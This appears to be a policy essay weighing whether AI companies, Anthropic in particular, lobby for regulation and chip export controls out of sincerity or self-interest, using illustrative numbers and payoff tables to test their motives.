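On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, gets rules made for its own benefit. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said hurt start-ups.

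The charge is sound in theory. Suppose a new reporting rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $20 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer, and the more frightened the public was, the easier the rule would be to pass.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* recounts that he said Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that he compared the bill's requirements to the labels on food and medicine. A week after the charge, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he said Anthropic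 had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption means the start-up in the example above would pay nothing, but it does not answer the narrower charge that the rules favour Anthropic over its large rivals. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic had published one in 2023, so the requirement costs it little, while Meta or xAI may have to change more. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly before it passed, which could reflect self-interest, belief in the law, or both.

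Anthropic has since proposed rules that would restrict it more. Under its July 2026 proposal, governments could verify developers' safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Few companies were as likely to have a release blocked. But nobody has enacted the proposal, so it has not yet stopped Anthropic from releasing a model.

Sacks had interests too, as a venture capitalist who had invested in xAI and Meta. Neither his investments nor Anthropic's revenue shows whether his charge is true.

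### One race, two policies on chips

Nvidia and Anthropic both want America to win, but they disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks agreed that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei said the real danger to America's lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves", not a state law that applied only to the largest companies.

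Each policy follows from a view of how long the contest will last. Suppose Chinese developers would buy 10 units of American computing power a year if they could. If the United States refuses to sell, China's own chipmakers produce an extra 2 units in the first year, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and so on. The numbers are invented, but Nvidia's supporters fear this pattern.

| Years from now | Total gained if America sells | Total gained if America refuses |
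|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 |
| 12 | 120 | 156 |

Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough within five years should refuse to sell American chips to China, while someone who expects a commercial contest lasting decades may prefer to sell them. Evidence could narrow their disagreement. If Chinese chipmakers expand no faster when American chips are unavailable, the case for selling weakens.

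Each company's policy also suits its business. Nvidia sells the chips. Anthropic competes with the developers who would buy them, and American developers might get the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tighter controls, although those three companies also compete with Chinese AI. They buy and sell many things besides AI models, so it is harder to tell which policy would serve their interests.

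In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls the claim that slowing down would hand victory to China "a self-serving con". He cites the administration's chip policy as evidence, saying that a government truly worried about a foreign threat would not be arming it. Chris Hyams is a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI rules.

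But reopening chip sales contradicts the administration's talk of a race only if the race is for a decisive breakthrough. It fits Sacks's idea of winning, in which the world runs on American technology. Hyams's objection is stronger against anyone who treats the race as a matter of national survival when opposing safety rules but a matter of market share when approving chip sales.

The two camps also draw different conclusions from the fact that some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. Hyams argues that China would probably slow down if America did, because there would be less to copy, while Anthropic argues that America should stop the copying to protect its lead.

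### How to test for sincerity

A person's interest in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to believe the opposite. If a roofer says that a roof leaks, the homeowner should remember that the roofer will be paid to mend it, and then look at the roof.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a race with China is real. A company that profits from the idea would warn of a race 95 per cent of the time if there were one and 85 per cent if there were not. Its warning should raise the person's estimate only to 53 per cent. A speaker who loses by giving the same warning might give it 40 per cent of the time if the race were real and 5 per cent if it were not. That warning should raise the estimate to 89 per cent.

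A useful test is whether speakers invoke the race only when it suits them. Someone who believes in the race should accept the policies that follow from it, even when they cost them money. A developer, for instance, should welcome a legal duty to guard its models against Chinese spies, and a chipmaker should at least consider giving up sales.

The proposals that Transformer lists from OpenAI's 2025 submission would all have helped OpenAI, so they do not show whether the company was sincere. Nvidia's position on chips is no more informative. There is slightly more reason to doubt Zuckerberg, who warned about Chinese companies only after he had tried to do business in China, but people can honestly change their minds in two years.

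Anthropic passes this test in one respect. Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and that no other frontier developer had done so by October 2025. The company is the only source given for how much it lost. Its support for chip controls doesn't count as a second pass, because the controls weaken its competitors.

Politicians' motives are harder to test, because a policy affects their votes more than their finances. Arbel and Tokson also quote a Democrat, Senator Chuck Schumer, warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. When both parties use an argument for different ends, its popularity is little evidence of whose interests it serves, and perhaps little evidence of whether it is true.

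Another weakness of the test is that belief and interest tend to go together. People who think AI will decide the balance of power are more likely to work for defence companies or found AI laboratories, and they then profit from what they already believed. Soon after his essay on the race, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He stood to lose money if he was wrong about demand for AI, which suggests that he believed what he wrote about demand. But the fund would profit from a boom in data centres whether or not China was racing.

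### When a company wants rules for everyone

Economists such as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have a less suspicious explanation for why companies lobby for regulation. They argue that shared rules can benefit a firm in a race. In the payoff table for developers A and B, a rule that bound both would raise each one's total from −3 to 5, while a rule that bound only one would lower that developer's total to −4.

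A selfish developer in that position would lobby for the common rule but refuse to follow it alone, and could truthfully give competition as the reason. The public would also gain, so the lobbying would not be regulatory capture in any harmful sense. OpenAI used China as an argument against state laws in 2025, then proposed common safety standards in November 2026, after pausing its own training. The pause could explain the apparent inconsistency, since a company that has started holding back has a new reason to want its rivals to do the same.

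The same table also shows why suspicion is reasonable. A developer that could hurry while a rule held its rival back would do better still, getting 6. Its support for regulation in general therefore doesn't show which rule it wants. The details matter more: who is exempt, whether the rule copies what the company already does, and whether a leader could use it to stop others from catching up. A common limit on the speed of progress would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

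Matthew Barnett thought developers who truly wanted everyone to slow down would be lobbying for international limits. In February 2026, Anthropic listed priorities for Public First Action that included transparency, export controls and rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but no limit on the speed of development. Its July proposal to let governments block dangerous releases came closer to such a limit, and Amodei asked for a slower pace in September. If Congress considers a binding limit, the companies' letters and their lobbyists' amendments will show whether they still want one when it would apply to their own next model.
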